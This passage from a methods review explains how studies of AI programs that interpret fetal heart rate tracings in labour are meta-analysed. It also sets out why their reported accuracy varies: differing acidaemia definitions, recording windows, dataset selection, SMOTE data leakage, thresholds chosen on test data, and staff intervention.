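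Averaging the percentages gives 77% for both measures, which is too low, because the program would reach 82% on both at a threshold halfway between the two hospitals' thresholds. Averaging the logits gives the correct 82%. But reviewers who pooled the two measures separately would still find large differences between the hospitals on each, and might conclude that the program worked differently in the two hospitals when only the threshold had changed.

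The bivariate random-effects model deals with this by analysing each study's sensitivity and specificity as a pair. Reitsma, Glas, Rutjes and colleagues (2005) proposed it for accuracy reviews in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures*. Derezea, Ades and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Support Document 25*, a methods guide written for NICE, set it out in two levels. The first describes chance within study i:

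TPᵢ ~ Binomial(n₁ᵢ, p₁ᵢ)

FPᵢ ~ Binomial(n₂ᵢ, p₂ᵢ)

Here n₁ᵢ and n₂ᵢ are the numbers of affected and unaffected babies, p₁ᵢ is the study's true sensitivity, and p₂ᵢ is its true false positive fraction, which is 1 − specificity. The second level describes how the true values vary between studies:

(logit p₁ᵢ, logit p₂ᵢ) ~ bivariate normal, with means m₁ and m₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and correlation ρ

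The pooled sensitivity is e^m₁ / (1 + e^m₁), and the pooled specificity is 1 / (1 + e^m₂).

The binomial level improves on the DerSimonian–Laird calculation, which fails when a program misses no cases because ln(TP / FN) then requires dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count. A program that flagged 10 babies out of 10 would then be counted as flagging 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, and Takwoingi and colleagues note that such corrections bias accuracy downwards. The binomial model avoids this bias because it uses the original counts.

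The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ do the same job as τ in the four-study example. They are hard to picture on the logit scale, so Derezea and colleagues convert them into the range that would contain 95% of studies:

| Standard deviation between studies | Range if the typical value is 60% | Range if the typical value is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50–69% | 86–93% |
| 0.5 | 36–80% | 77–96% |
| 1.0 | 17–91% | 56–98% |
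| 2.0 | 3–99% | 15–100% |

The correlation ρ measures how closely sensitivity and the false positive fraction rise and fall together across studies. Lowering the threshold raises both, so ρ should be positive if studies choose different thresholds. If thresholds were the only reason the true results differed, ρ would be 1. Reviewers who model specificity instead of the false positive fraction expect a negative correlation.

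Differences between studies other than the threshold can also produce a correlation. Derezea and colleagues analysed 19 studies of a blood test for acute heart failure, all with roughly the same numerical cut-off, and still estimated ρ at 0.49, though with an interval from −0.15 to 0.85. Specificity also varied widely despite the similar cut-offs. The pooled specificity was 63%, and its standard deviation between studies was 1.09, which implies that the true specificity could be anywhere from about 17% to 94% in different places.

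### The summary ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve. Most studies in a review report results at only one threshold, so each gives a single point, and reviewers fit a summary ROC curve to these points.

The standard way to do this is the hierarchical summary ROC model, or HSROC. It gives each study its own ROC curve and a position on that curve:

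logit p₁ᵢ = e^(−β/2) × (θᵢ + αᵢ/2)

logit p₂ᵢ = e^(β/2) × (θᵢ − αᵢ/2)

A higher θ means the program flags more babies, both affected and unaffected, and a higher α means it separates the two groups better. β describes how lopsided the curve is, and all studies share it because one point is not enough to work out a curve's shape. In the two-hospital example, β is 0 and α is 3 in both hospitals, while θ is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. In the model, the whole difference between them is therefore due to the threshold.

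The hierarchical and bivariate models are mathematically the same unless reviewers add characteristics of the studies, such as the year or country. Reviewers can fit either one and convert the results:

β = ln(σ₂ / σ₁)

variance of α = 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

variance of θ = ½σ₁σ₂(1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1, the variance of α is zero and all the true results lie on one curve. With Λ for the average of α, the summary curve is:

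logit(sensitivity) = e^(−β) × logit(false positive fraction) + e^(−β/2) × Λ

A single pooled point is most useful when every study used the same threshold, while a curve is better when thresholds differ or depend on a reader's judgement. Derezea and colleagues illustrate the use of a curve with 45 studies of X-rays for early tooth decay. Pooled sensitivity was about 50% and specificity about 90%, with a correlation of 0.52. The standard deviation of α was 1.44, so dentists' differing thresholds explained only part of the variation.

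The summary curve does not show thresholds, so a hospital cannot use it to choose one. Derezea and colleagues describe another model that estimates accuracy at each numerical threshold, provided that the studies report their thresholds. This model could work for several studies of one CTG program but not for a mixture of programs, because a score of 0.5 from one neural network may not mean the same as 0.5 from another.

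All these methods assume that the reference standard is free of error. This is optimistic when the standard is an expert's reading of the tracing, or when cord pH is used as a proxy for injury.

### Averages of accuracy, AUC or kappa

Overall accuracy mixes sensitivity and specificity in proportions that depend on π, the share of babies in the study who are affected:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

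The program in the two-hospital example has an accuracy of 65% at the first hospital and 90% at the second if 8% of babies are affected, but 77% at both if half are affected. An average of accuracy percentages, like those Salih and colleagues calculated for each technique, therefore depends partly on which babies the developers included and where they set the alarm.

Because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, it cannot show how many affected babies a program would miss in use. The program has an AUC of 0.89 in both hospitals but misses 8% of affected babies in one and 38% in the other. A pooled AUC measures how well programs rank babies on average, which helps developers compare methods. A hospital, however, has to pick a threshold and accept the resulting missed cases and false alarms.

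An average kappa estimates only how closely programs match experts, whether or not the experts are right.

Derezea and colleagues also advise against pooling positive predictive values, because these depend on how common the condition is, but *Prediction Models for Intrauterine Growth Restriction Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* includes a pooled value. The review pooled sensitivity and specificity separately on the logit scale, as in the four-study example, so its results do not show how the two vary together.

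### The limits of I²

Reviewers usually describe heterogeneity with I², which they calculate from Q:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the four invented studies, I² is 8.32 / 11.32, or 73%. I² is a share of the observed variation, not a measure of how much the studies differ, and it grows with the size of the studies. If every count in the example were ten times larger, the four sensitivities would be the same and τ would rise only from 0.57 to 0.66, but I² would rise to 97%. An I² near 100% may mean large differences between hospitals, or modest differences that large studies have measured precisely.

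I² is also limited for accuracy data because it is calculated for one measure at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of different thresholds from real differences in performance. If the studies were large, the program in the two hospitals would produce a high I² for both sensitivity and specificity, even though the program had not changed.

Reviewers still use I² widely. White and colleagues examined 242 reviews of medical imaging tests and found that 185 reported I², including 122 that had fitted a bivariate model and so had better measures available. An earlier survey, *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies*, found that 18 of 53 reviews had used a bivariate model. Of those 18, one reported τ² and two drew a prediction ellipse, the region of the ROC plot where a new study's true sensitivity and specificity would probably fall. White and colleagues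 recommend drawing this region when a review has at least ten studies.

### Fitting the model to few studies

The bivariate model estimates five quantities: two averages, two variances and a correlation. The software finds them by repeated adjustment, and with few studies it may never reach a stable answer. Takwoingi and colleagues give the example of a review of CT scans for suspected fractures of the scaphoid, a bone in the wrist. The six studies included 211 patients, 44 of whom had a fracture. All six reported a specificity of 100%, and five also reported a sensitivity of 100%. The bivariate model failed despite numerous attempts because there was almost no variation from which to estimate the variances or the correlation.

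They then simulated reviews with 5, 10 or 20 studies of 20 to 200 people each, creating 10,000 data sets for each of 54 scenarios. In the scenarios with the fewest affected people (5%), a typical study had only five or six cases. The software often estimated the correlation as exactly +1 or −1, which would mean that thresholds explained all of the variation or none. Failures were most common with few studies, few affected people and very accurate tests. When the true accuracy did not vary between studies, even a simplified version of the model converged in as few as 13% of the simulated reviews.

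Takwoingi and colleagues recommend falling back on two separate random-effects models, one for sensitivity and one for specificity, that still use the binomial counts. These usually give similar pooled figures, but reviewers can no longer draw a joint region for the two measures. Derezea and colleagues prefer a Bayesian approach, in which reviewers specify plausible values of σ and ρ beforehand. This often gets the full model to work, but neither approach makes up for having only a few small studies, and with so little data the Bayesian result depends heavily on the values the reviewers specified.

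### A high pooled AUC with a wide prediction interval

*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 31 models from 26 studies. The models use mostly clinical records and laboratory tests to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
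| AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 32% to 96% |
| Specificity | 88% | 49% to 99% |

The AUC of 0.91 is high and has a narrow confidence interval (0.87 to 0.92), but the prediction interval for sensitivity means that a similar model could miss anywhere from 4% to 68% of cases in a new hospital. With 31 models, a shortage of studies explains much less of this width than in the four-study example. The interval implies a standard deviation between studies of almost 1 on the logit scale.

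The pooled sensitivity of 81% may be slightly too high. Its confidence interval (70% to 83%) and its prediction interval are both centred on about 77% on the logit scale, which suggests that the 81% was calculated separately. Liu and colleagues also used each study's own "optimal" threshold, which they warn probably inflated the results.

They calculated the intervals with the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method, which generally gives wider intervals than DerSimonian–Laird when studies disagree. For the four invented studies, with the same τ², it would widen the confidence interval from 61–86% to 48–91%.

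Seven of the models had been externally validated, meaning they were tested on patients from a different place or period than those used to build them. Their pooled AUC was again 0.91, even though their pooled sensitivity was only 68%, with a prediction interval from 25% to 94%.

Liu and colleagues pooled sensitivity and specificity separately because they judged a bivariate model unfeasible with such extreme heterogeneity and no standard thresholds. That reasoning is doubtful, because differing thresholds are one of the main reasons to use a bivariate model, and in simulations by Takwoingi and colleagues the full bivariate model was easier to fit when there was more heterogeneity or there were more studies.

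They also found only a weak correlation between sensitivity and the false positive fraction (0.25, P = 0.17), and concluded that thresholds were not the main cause of the variation. A non-significant result from 31 models is weak evidence for this conclusion, but the individual results support it. Six of the models had a specificity of exactly 90%, yet their sensitivities ranged from 28% to 88%.

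## Why do studies of the same task report such different accuracy?

Published AUCs for models that read tracings in labour range from 0.68 to over 0.95, according to *A Foundation Model Approach for Fetal Stress Prediction During Labor* (2026). Some models are better than others, but much of the spread arises because the studies differ in which babies they count as affected, which part of the tracing they give the model and which births they leave out.

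### Which babies count as affected

The pH cut-off alone can change a program's sensitivity considerably. *Computerized cardiotocography analysis during labor* describes a test of OxSys on more than 20,000 past births. The program, which relies mainly on decelerative capacity, a measure of how the heart rate slows, flagged 36.1% of the babies with a pH below 7.05 but only 24.7% of those below 7.15. The higher cut-off includes babies with milder acidaemia, whose tracings probably look more like those of healthy babies.

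A higher pH cut-off also gives developers more examples of affected babies for training, though those babies are less ill on average. Varisco and colleagues report that between 1% and 3% of newborns have a pH below 7.10, fewer than half as many as have a pH below 7.20.

Chudáček, Spilka and colleagues (2014), in *Open access intrapartum CTG database*, surveyed the recordings behind 22 earlier studies. Those studies separated normal from abnormal cases using a pH threshold of 7.05, 7.10, 7.15 or 7.20, or using base deficit, Apgar scores or the opinions of between one and 17 clinicians. One study counted a baby as abnormal if its birth weight was in the lowest tenth, even if its pH was normal. Chudáček and colleagues concluded that the studies' results could not be meaningfully compared.

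Some researchers leave out babies who were neither acidaemic nor clearly healthy. In *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia*, Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026) compared 364 Swedish babies with acidaemia, most with a pH below 7.05, with 728 babies whose pH was at least 7.15 and whose later Apgar scores were 9 or 10. Staff on a labour ward also have to assess the babies in between. Many of these babies would probably have worrying tracings without meeting the definition of acidaemia, so specificity on a real ward would probably be lower than in this comparison.

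Including Apgar scores in the definition of a poor outcome changes which babies count as affected. In *Deep neural network-based classification of cardiotocograms outperformed conventional algorithms*, a baby counted as affected if its pH was below 7.20 or its one-minute Apgar score was below 7. A baby who was slow to breathe for a reason other than oxygen shortage would meet that definition even with a normal pH. The study's network, CTG-net, had an AUC of 0.73.

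Many and Many (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, describe a deep-learning study, probably by researchers at Google, that compared models trained on cord pH with models trained on Apgar scores. The pH models tended to do better. The AUC for detecting a pH below 7.20 was about 0.68, similar to that of expert clinicians. One plausible reason is that staff judge Apgar scores by eye, so those labels contain errors that no model could predict from the heart rate.

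However, the kind of label cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy. *Computerized cardiotocography analysis during labor* reports that a network trained on Apgar scores reached an AUC of 0.95 on 38,073 recordings, one of the highest in the field. The choice of recordings and the definition of a low score may matter as much as whether the label is based on Apgar or pH.

### How close to birth the recording ends

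Most models use only recordings from the end of labour. *DeepCTG® 1.0* (Ben M’Barek, Jauvion and colleagues, 2023), for example, predicts acidaemia from four features of the last 30 minutes of available recording. This probably makes the task easier, because a baby who is short of oxygen at birth is more likely to show signs of it near the end of labour than two hours earlier.

Using only the end of the tracing also makes the prediction less useful. *Time-Dependent Association Between Cardiotocographic Features and Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* describes two models that predict a pH of 7.05 or lower. One had a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 85% using the last 30 minutes, and the other had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 97% using the last 15. By then an emergency caesarean is unlikely to help. These results show that a model can recognise a baby already in difficulty,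 but not that it could have given staff enough warning to act.

Some researchers have tried to predict problems earlier. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Predicting Adverse Birth Outcomes* uses data from early labour, and *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* introduces "time to predict", a measure of how early in the tracing a model detects a problem. In *Longitudinal fetal heart rate analysis identifies neonates with metabolic acidemia* (2026), the model follows the whole tracing to identify acidaemia serious enough for doctors to cool the baby to protect its brain. A model with a modest AUC an hour before birth could be more useful than one with a high AUC in the last ten minutes.

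According to *A Foundation Model Approach for Fetal Stress Prediction During Labor*, developers typically cut recordings of 60 to 90 minutes into pieces of 3 to 10 minutes and label every piece with the baby's final pH. A 90-minute recording gives 30 three-minute pieces. If the baby ran short of oxygen only in the last 15 minutes, 25 of the 30 are labelled "acidaemia" although nothing was wrong at the time. A model should not be able to recognise many of those 25, so a near-perfect score on such pieces is a reason to look for a mistake in the test.

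### The stage of labour

The first stage of labour lasts until the cervix is fully open, and the second ends with the birth. *Computerized cardiotocography analysis during labor* describes work by Abry and colleagues, who found that the heart rate behaves so differently in the two stages that each needs its own model. The signal is also poorer in the second stage. In the Czech CTU-UHB collection, an average of 31% of it is missing or noisy, about twice the share in the earlier parts of the recordings that Chudáček and colleagues measured.

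Cord pH normally falls during the second (pushing) stage of labour, so the meaning of a given value can depend on when the baby is born. Fogelberg and colleagues set their cut-off at 7.10 for babies born by caesarean in the first stage and 7.05 for all others. They reasoned that a baby with a pH of 7.08 before the second stage had little reserve left and would probably have got worse if labour had continued. Under a single cut-off of 7.05, that baby would count as healthy and a warning about it would count as a false alarm.

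### Caesareans and missing signal

Caesareans can also make a correct warning look like a mistake. If staff see a worrying tracing and deliver the baby within minutes, the baby's pH may be normal because they acted, and a model's warning about the same tracing would then count as a false positive. Chudáček and colleagues give this as the best example of why a tracing and a pH value may not match.

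A researcher can avoid the problem by leaving out caesareans, but this removes many of the births that worried staff most. In the Swedish study, 26% of the babies with acidaemia were born by caesarean, compared with fewer than 2% of the others.

Rules about signal quality can unintentionally have the same effect. *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Breda, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) included only births with a usable signal for at least 70% of the final 30 minutes. That left only vaginal births, presumably because staff disconnect the monitor when they take a woman to the operating theatre. The model may work well for women having caesareans, but the study could not test this.

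The effect of such a rule can be calculated for the Czech recordings. *Automatic classification of fetal heart rate based on a multi-scale LSTM network* counts 113 babies with a pH of 7.15 or lower among the 552. For *Fetal Heart Rate Fragmentation*, researchers kept only recordings that had lost less than 15% of the signal in the last hour, which left 246 births, 39 of them at or below that pH. The rule removed 65% of the babies with a low pH, compared with 53% of the others. It also removed 45 of the 46 caesareans. Babies in difficulty seem to have worse recordings, so a test on clean signals disproportionately leaves them out.

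### Clinical information and the alarm threshold

Midwives and doctors know more than the tracing shows, including the length of the pregnancy, the baby's estimated weight and the mother's medical history. Some developers also give models this kind of information, which can help because some conditions raise the risk regardless of the heart rate. For example, *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters* identifies pre-eclampsia and pre-existing diabetes as independent predictors of a pH below 7.20.

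A model given information about these conditions can rank babies better than chance even without heart rate data. Its AUC therefore reflects both the tracing and the medical history, so reviewers should not compare it directly with the AUC of a model that uses only the tracing.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the alarm threshold, though the AUC does not. Fogelberg and colleagues applied several sets of reading rules to the same 1,092 tracings and counted "pathological" as an alarm. FIGO's rules had a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 93%, while NICE's had 87% and 71%.

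NICE's rules have much higher sensitivity than FIGO's, but the two sets of rules separate affected from unaffected babies about equally well. The sum of the logits of sensitivity and specificity, which measures this separation if a test's ROC curve is symmetrical, is 2.6 for FIGO and 2.8 for NICE. Most of the difference between the rules is in how readily they flag a tracing as abnormal.

Software developers make the same choice when they set a threshold. They often pick the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does. This method gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, though a hospital may value them very differently.

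### The Czech recordings

The two public collections that most developers use differ in almost every respect that affects accuracy. For one of them, CTU-UHB, Chudáček and colleagues chose 552 births from 9,164 recorded at the University Hospital in Brno between 2010 and 2012. Each recording contains up to 90 minutes of continuous heart rate and contraction signals and ends, on average, less than three minutes before birth. Every baby has a cord pH measurement.

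Chudáček and colleagues selected recordings by clinical criteria rather than at random. They included only single babies born at 37 weeks or later, and excluded pregnancies with complications, babies with known growth restriction, and labours with a second stage longer than 30 minutes. To include enough sick babies, they accepted a shorter stretch of first-stage recording when the pH was 7.15 or lower, and added 16 caesareans in which the pH was 7.05 or lower. They also added 30 caesareans with normal outcomes for comparison.

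As a result, about a third of the babies in the collection born by caesarean have severe acidaemia, compared with roughly 6% of those born vaginally. A model that picked up signs of an approaching caesarean would therefore appear to detect acidaemia. Chudáček and colleagues included the comparison group so that researchers could analyse caesareans separately.

The collection also contains no babies with HIE or seizures, so researchers can use it to test whether a model recognises acidaemia, but not whether it recognises babies who will be injured.

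Even on these shared recordings, researchers have not agreed on which babies are affected:

| Definition | Recordings | Affected babies |
|---|---|---|
| pH of 7.15 or lower | 552 | 113 |
| pH of 7.15 or lower, with less than 15% of the signal missing | 246 | 39 |
| pH below 7.05 | 552 | 44 |
| "Acidosis" in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model* | 552 | 29 |

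The last count comes from *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model*, which uses CTU-UHB to test a model built on other births. Studies also use different windows of the recording. Some use the last hour, while *Investigating pH based evaluation of fetal heart rate (FHR) recordings* uses the last 30 minutes of the first stage. Two studies can therefore both test on CTU-UHB but predict different outcomes from different parts of labour.

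### The UCI recordings

The second collection, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Cardiotocography* (2010), covers 2,126 recordings but doesn't include the original signals. For each recording it gives 21 numbers that a program calculated, such as the baseline, the accelerations per second and the percentage of time with abnormal short-term variability. Three obstetricians also classified each tracing as normal, suspect or pathological, and the label is their consensus.

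The repository's description does not state whether the women were in labour, and the data include no cord pH. Chudáček and colleagues excluded a study of these recordings from their survey, which covered only signals from labour, and noted that the collection contains only features. Reviewers should not count results from this collection as evidence about monitoring in labour unless they can establish where the recordings came from.

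Scores on these data are often close to perfect. Hawrami, Cengiz and Dünder (2026), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Fetal Health Classification*, compared seven kinds of model and several ways of correcting for the small number of pathological tracings. Their best random forests had an AUC of about 0.99. They also list earlier results on fetal health data, including one by Ocak, who classified 99.3% of normal and 100% of pathological tracings correctly.

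### Copying an expert is easier than predicting acidaemia

On the UCI recordings, a model only has to learn how the three experts combined the features it receives. Cord pH also depends on things the tracing shows poorly or not at all, such as how much reserve the baby had and how quickly staff delivered it.

The Swedish data show how much the choice of reference standard matters. A program that copied the FIGO readings in that study perfectly would have an AUC of 1 against the readers. Against cord pH, it would have the readers' own sensitivity of 51% and specificity of 93%, and an AUC of 0.72, which is the average of the two because there is only one threshold.

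The same program might do even worse on the Czech recordings. *Computerized cardiotocography analysis during labor* reports that Gatellier and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.57 for FIGO's guidelines on those recordings, compared with 0.72 for their own statistical model. *Integrated Deep Learning and Supervised Machine Learning Model for Predictive Fetal Monitoring* (Gude and Corns, 2022) reports that only about 30% of the babies with a pathological tracing had acidosis, and that most of the babies with acidosis had a tracing in the supposedly safer "suspect" category.

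The test by Hawrami and colleagues supports the claim that software can reproduce a panel's categories from a list of measurements, which could make reading more consistent. This is narrower than their own claim that the findings support the use of such models in clinical settings.

Researchers can separate the two tasks by scoring one set of recordings both ways. The CTU-UHB collection allows this because *Open access intrapartum CTG database (CTU-UHB database)*, from Czech Technical University in Prague, provides nine obstetricians' readings for the same births.

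### What the larger recent studies found

Models score much lower when they are judged against cord pH. Many and Many put typical AUCs for AI applied to CTG at 0.60 to 0.70. On the Czech recordings, properly evaluated methods reach 0.68 to 0.75, according to *A Foundation Model Approach for Fetal Stress Prediction During Labor*. Some results are much higher, such as the AUC of 0.98 that other papers report for the neural network *DeepFHR* on the same recordings. Because the births and the kind of outcome are the same, a gap that large more likely reflects how the developers tested the model than a real advance.

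Many and Many's range looks slightly pessimistic for the largest studies. They did not search systematically, and they name small data sets as one reason for the modest results. *DeepCTG 2.0* trained a neural network on 27,662 births in five centres, 464 of them with a pH below 7.05. The AUC for detecting those babies ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 across centres. The network design and the cut-off were the same everywhere, so the variation must be due to differences between hospitals or to chance.

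A smaller 2026 study, *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model*, used the last hour before birth from 1,217 patients, 59 of whom had babies with acidosis. Training the network first on unlabelled recordings, to learn the general shape of heart rate signals, raised its AUC from 0.68 to 0.70. Mendis, Karmakar and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Database Evaluation of Deep Learning Methods for Intrapartum Cardiotocography Classification*, had 9,887 recordings with pH measurements. They name the lack of a standard way to evaluate models as one of the main obstacles to progress.

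Other recent teams have used experts' readings as the standard. Park and colleagues collected tracings from 22,522 deliveries in 14 South Korean hospitals and cut them into five-minute segments. Two obstetricians judged each segment, and a senior colleague decided when they disagreed. The model's AUC was 0.88 in the hospitals that supplied the training data and between 0.86 and 0.90 in three others.

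Park and colleagues chose obstetricians' readings as the standard because, they argue, obstetricians act on patterns as they appear and rarely use predictions of acidosis. That is a good reason to build such a tool, but the choice means that 0.88 measures agreement with obstetricians. The readings were somewhat related to the babies' condition, since 10.5% of those with abnormal tracings needed intubation, compared with 5.9% of the rest. Average Apgar scores at five minutes were almost the same, at 8.7 and 8.9. The sample also included planned deliveries, and more than half of the births were caesareans, so some of the women may not have been in labour.

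In *Artificial Intelligence-Assistant Cardiotocography*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for a biotechnology company, gave their model the even narrower task of matching experts' marks on individual features. The AUC was 0.96 for the size of the heart rate's fluctuations but 0.72 for how often they occur, so even within one study of one model, the result depends on which feature is assessed.

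Other studies use case-control samples. In *Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Acidemia Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring Recording Parameters*, researchers at a Spanish hospital chose two healthy babies for every baby with a pH below 7.10, and their random forest had an AUC of 0.865.

The table below compares that study with four others. The unweighted average of the five AUCs is 0.85, using the midpoint where a study gives a range. Without the two studies that used experts' readings as the right answer, the average is 0.79. Neither average is an estimate of how well AI detects acidaemia, because the five studies all define an affected baby differently.

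| Study | Sample | What counted as affected | Share affected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepCTG 2.0* | 27,662 births, five centres | Cord pH below 7.05 | 1.7% of births | 0.74–0.83 |
| *Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Acidemia Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring Recording Parameters* | 378 births, one hospital | Cord pH below 7.10 | One third, by design | 0.865 |
| *Deep neural network-based classification of cardiotocograms outperformed conventional algorithms* | 324 births | Cord pH below 7.20, or one-minute Apgar score below 7 | Half | 0.73 |
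| Park and colleagues | 22,522 deliveries, 14 hospitals | Obstetricians judged a five-minute segment abnormal | About 16% of recorded time | 0.86–0.90 |
| Hawrami and colleagues | 2,126 UCI recordings | Experts' category: normal, suspect or pathological | Under 10% pathological | 0.99 |

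## Which faults in study design bias the reported accuracy?

Two studies can define an affected baby in the same way and still report very different accuracy, because researchers may select births that are unusually easy to classify or test a model partly on data used to train it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging prediction models, defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. Most of the common faults make a model look better than it is, but the way staff respond to tracings in labour can make it look worse.

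### Selecting the easy births

Sampling only clear cases and clear controls raises both sensitivity and specificity, because it leaves out the births that a program is most likely to get wrong. In this invented example, a program reads the tracings from 1,000 births:

| Group | Babies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe acidaemia | 20 | 16 |
| Mild acidaemia | 30 | 12 |
| No acidaemia, but a pH only just above the cut-off | 200 | 60 |
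| Clearly healthy | 750 | 75 |

Across all the births, sensitivity is 56% (28 of 50) and specificity is 86% (815 of 950). A researcher who kept only the first and last groups would report 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for the same program.

A high share of affected babies does not by itself bias sensitivity, specificity or AUC. In *Large Language Model Inference Versus Clinician Judgment*, Karmakar, Spessot and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, on screenshots of tracings from 1,000 labours, half of them with asphyxia. If researchers draw both halves of such a sample at random, these three measures are the same on average as in ordinary births. Overall accuracy and positive predictive value differ, because asphyxia occurs in far fewer than half of ordinary births.

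Dropping poor-quality tracings usually raises accuracy too. Suppose that 20 of 100 affected babies have unreadable tracings and the program flags 64 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 80% if the researcher drops the unreadable tracings, but 64% if they count as missed cases. The second figure is closer to the program's performance on a labour ward, since a baby with a bad signal still needs care. Exclusions can be very large. *Deep neural network-based classification of cardiotocograms outperformed conventional algorithms* reports that only 78 of the 552 recordings in the Czech CTU-UHB collection met the selection criteria for testing CTG-net.

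### Synthetic babies and data leakage

Developers normally train a model on some births and test it on others. Data leakage occurs when information from the test births reaches the model during development, so the reported accuracy partly reflects memorised data rather than performance on new births.

One route is oversampling. Because affected babies are rare, many developers create artificial cases, often with a method called SMOTE, which generates each new case from values between those of two affected babies with similar measurements. For example, if one baby has a heart rate variability of 4 beats a minute and 10 decelerations, and another has 6 and 14, SMOTE might create a case with 5 and 12.

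Making synthetic babies from pairs of real ones is legitimate if the developer sets the test births aside first and uses only the rest. If the developer makes them before the split, a synthetic baby may go into the training set while one of the two real babies it was made from goes into the test set. The model then trains on a close imitation of a baby it will be tested on. Some synthetic babies also end up in the test set, where they resemble real babies from the training set.

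Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured the effect on 10,000 cases made of random numbers, with 10% labelled positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. The AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing, when they applied SMOTE after splitting the data, and 0.95 when they applied it before. Balancing the two groups turns 1,000 positive cases into 9,000, so about eight in nine positives in the test set would have been synthetic when SMOTE was applied first.

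Vandewiele and colleagues then looked at 24 machine-learning studies that used a public collection of 300 recordings of the uterus's electrical activity to predict preterm birth. Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data, and these reported AUCs of 0.89 to 0.99 or accuracies of 83% to 97%. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all eleven methods and could come close to the published results only by repeating the mistake. When they split the data first, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.62.

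These results do not show how many CTG studies have the same fault, because they concern preterm birth and use a signal other than the fetal heart rate. But O'Sullivan and colleagues note that CTG developers also use SMOTE, so readers should check whether a study split its data before oversampling. Correct oversampling gives modest gains at best, raising the AUC by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in the preterm studies. When Hawrami and colleagues compared methods on the UCI recordings, a random forest trained without resampling had the highest balanced accuracy (the share of tracings classified correctly in each category, averaged across categories), at 91%.

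Reported accuracy can also be inflated when developers cut one labour into segments and put some in the training set and others in the test set. Each recording has its own baseline, variability and pattern of noise, so a model can recognise the labour and repeat the label it learned for it, without having learned anything about oxygen shortage. The same can happen when developers make altered copies of a recording and these end up in both sets. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data by labour, or by mother if some women gave birth more than once.

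Kadarina, Basari and colleagues (2025), in *Scalogram-Based Multiclass Fetal State Classification Using Expert-Annotated CTG and SE-ResNet-50*, took this precaution with the Czech recordings. They made copies by shifting the signals in time and adding noise, then kept every copy of a recording on the same side of the split. Their model predicted the majority verdict of nine obstetricians with an AUC of 0.75. They list other models tested on the same collection, mostly against cord pH, with accuracies of up to 98.7%. A high figure is a good reason to check how the developers divided the data, though it does not prove leakage.

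The test set used by Kadarina and colleagues has a different weakness, because it also contains altered copies of recordings. They expanded the collection's 30 pathological recordings to 210, so the 15 pathological items in the test set probably come from only two or three women, far too few to show how well the model recognises a pathological tracing.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

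If researchers try every alarm threshold on the test births and report the best one, the accuracy they report is partly due to luck. A program that gives babies random scores should have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 100% on average. But if a researcher tests it on 20 affected and 20 unaffected babies and picks the threshold with the highest sum for those babies, that sum will average about 117%. With 200 babies in each group, it will average about 106%, so the bias is worst in small studies.

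Choosing the classification threshold on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the threshold on the training data. The AUC is inflated in a similar way when researchers try many models on the test set and report only the best one.

### When staff rescue the baby

When staff deliver a baby in time to prevent harm, a correct warning can count as a false alarm. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that such interventions make it hard to decide which babies should count as cases.

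The effect can be large. In another invented example, 40 babies out of 1,000 would develop acidaemia if nobody intervened. A program flags 30 of them and 96 of the other 960, so its true sensitivity is 75% and its true specificity is 90%. Staff recognise 20 of the 40 and deliver them before their pH falls. The program also flagged 18 of those 20, because the danger was fairly obvious. Only 20 babies now have acidaemia, and the program flagged 12 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 60%. The 18 correct warnings about babies who were delivered in time count as false alarms, which lowers measured specificity to 88%.

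The staff's measured sensitivity falls far more, from 50% to zero, because all the babies they correctly recognised as in danger now count as healthy. Comparing a program with the clinicians who were treating the women is therefore unfair to the clinicians.

The same problem can affect training. If staff nearly always act on the most alarming tracings, and most of those babies do well as a result, a model may learn that such tracings are fairly safe.

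Counting an emergency caesarean as a bad outcome gives a model credit for predicting what staff do. *Classification of caesarean section and normal vaginal deliveries* (Fergus, Hussain and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.99 for models trained on the Czech recordings to tell caesareans from vaginal births. Of the 46 caesareans counted as cases, 24 had no measured sign of a poor outcome. The study also counted at least 28 babies with a pH below 7.05 as normal because they were born vaginally.

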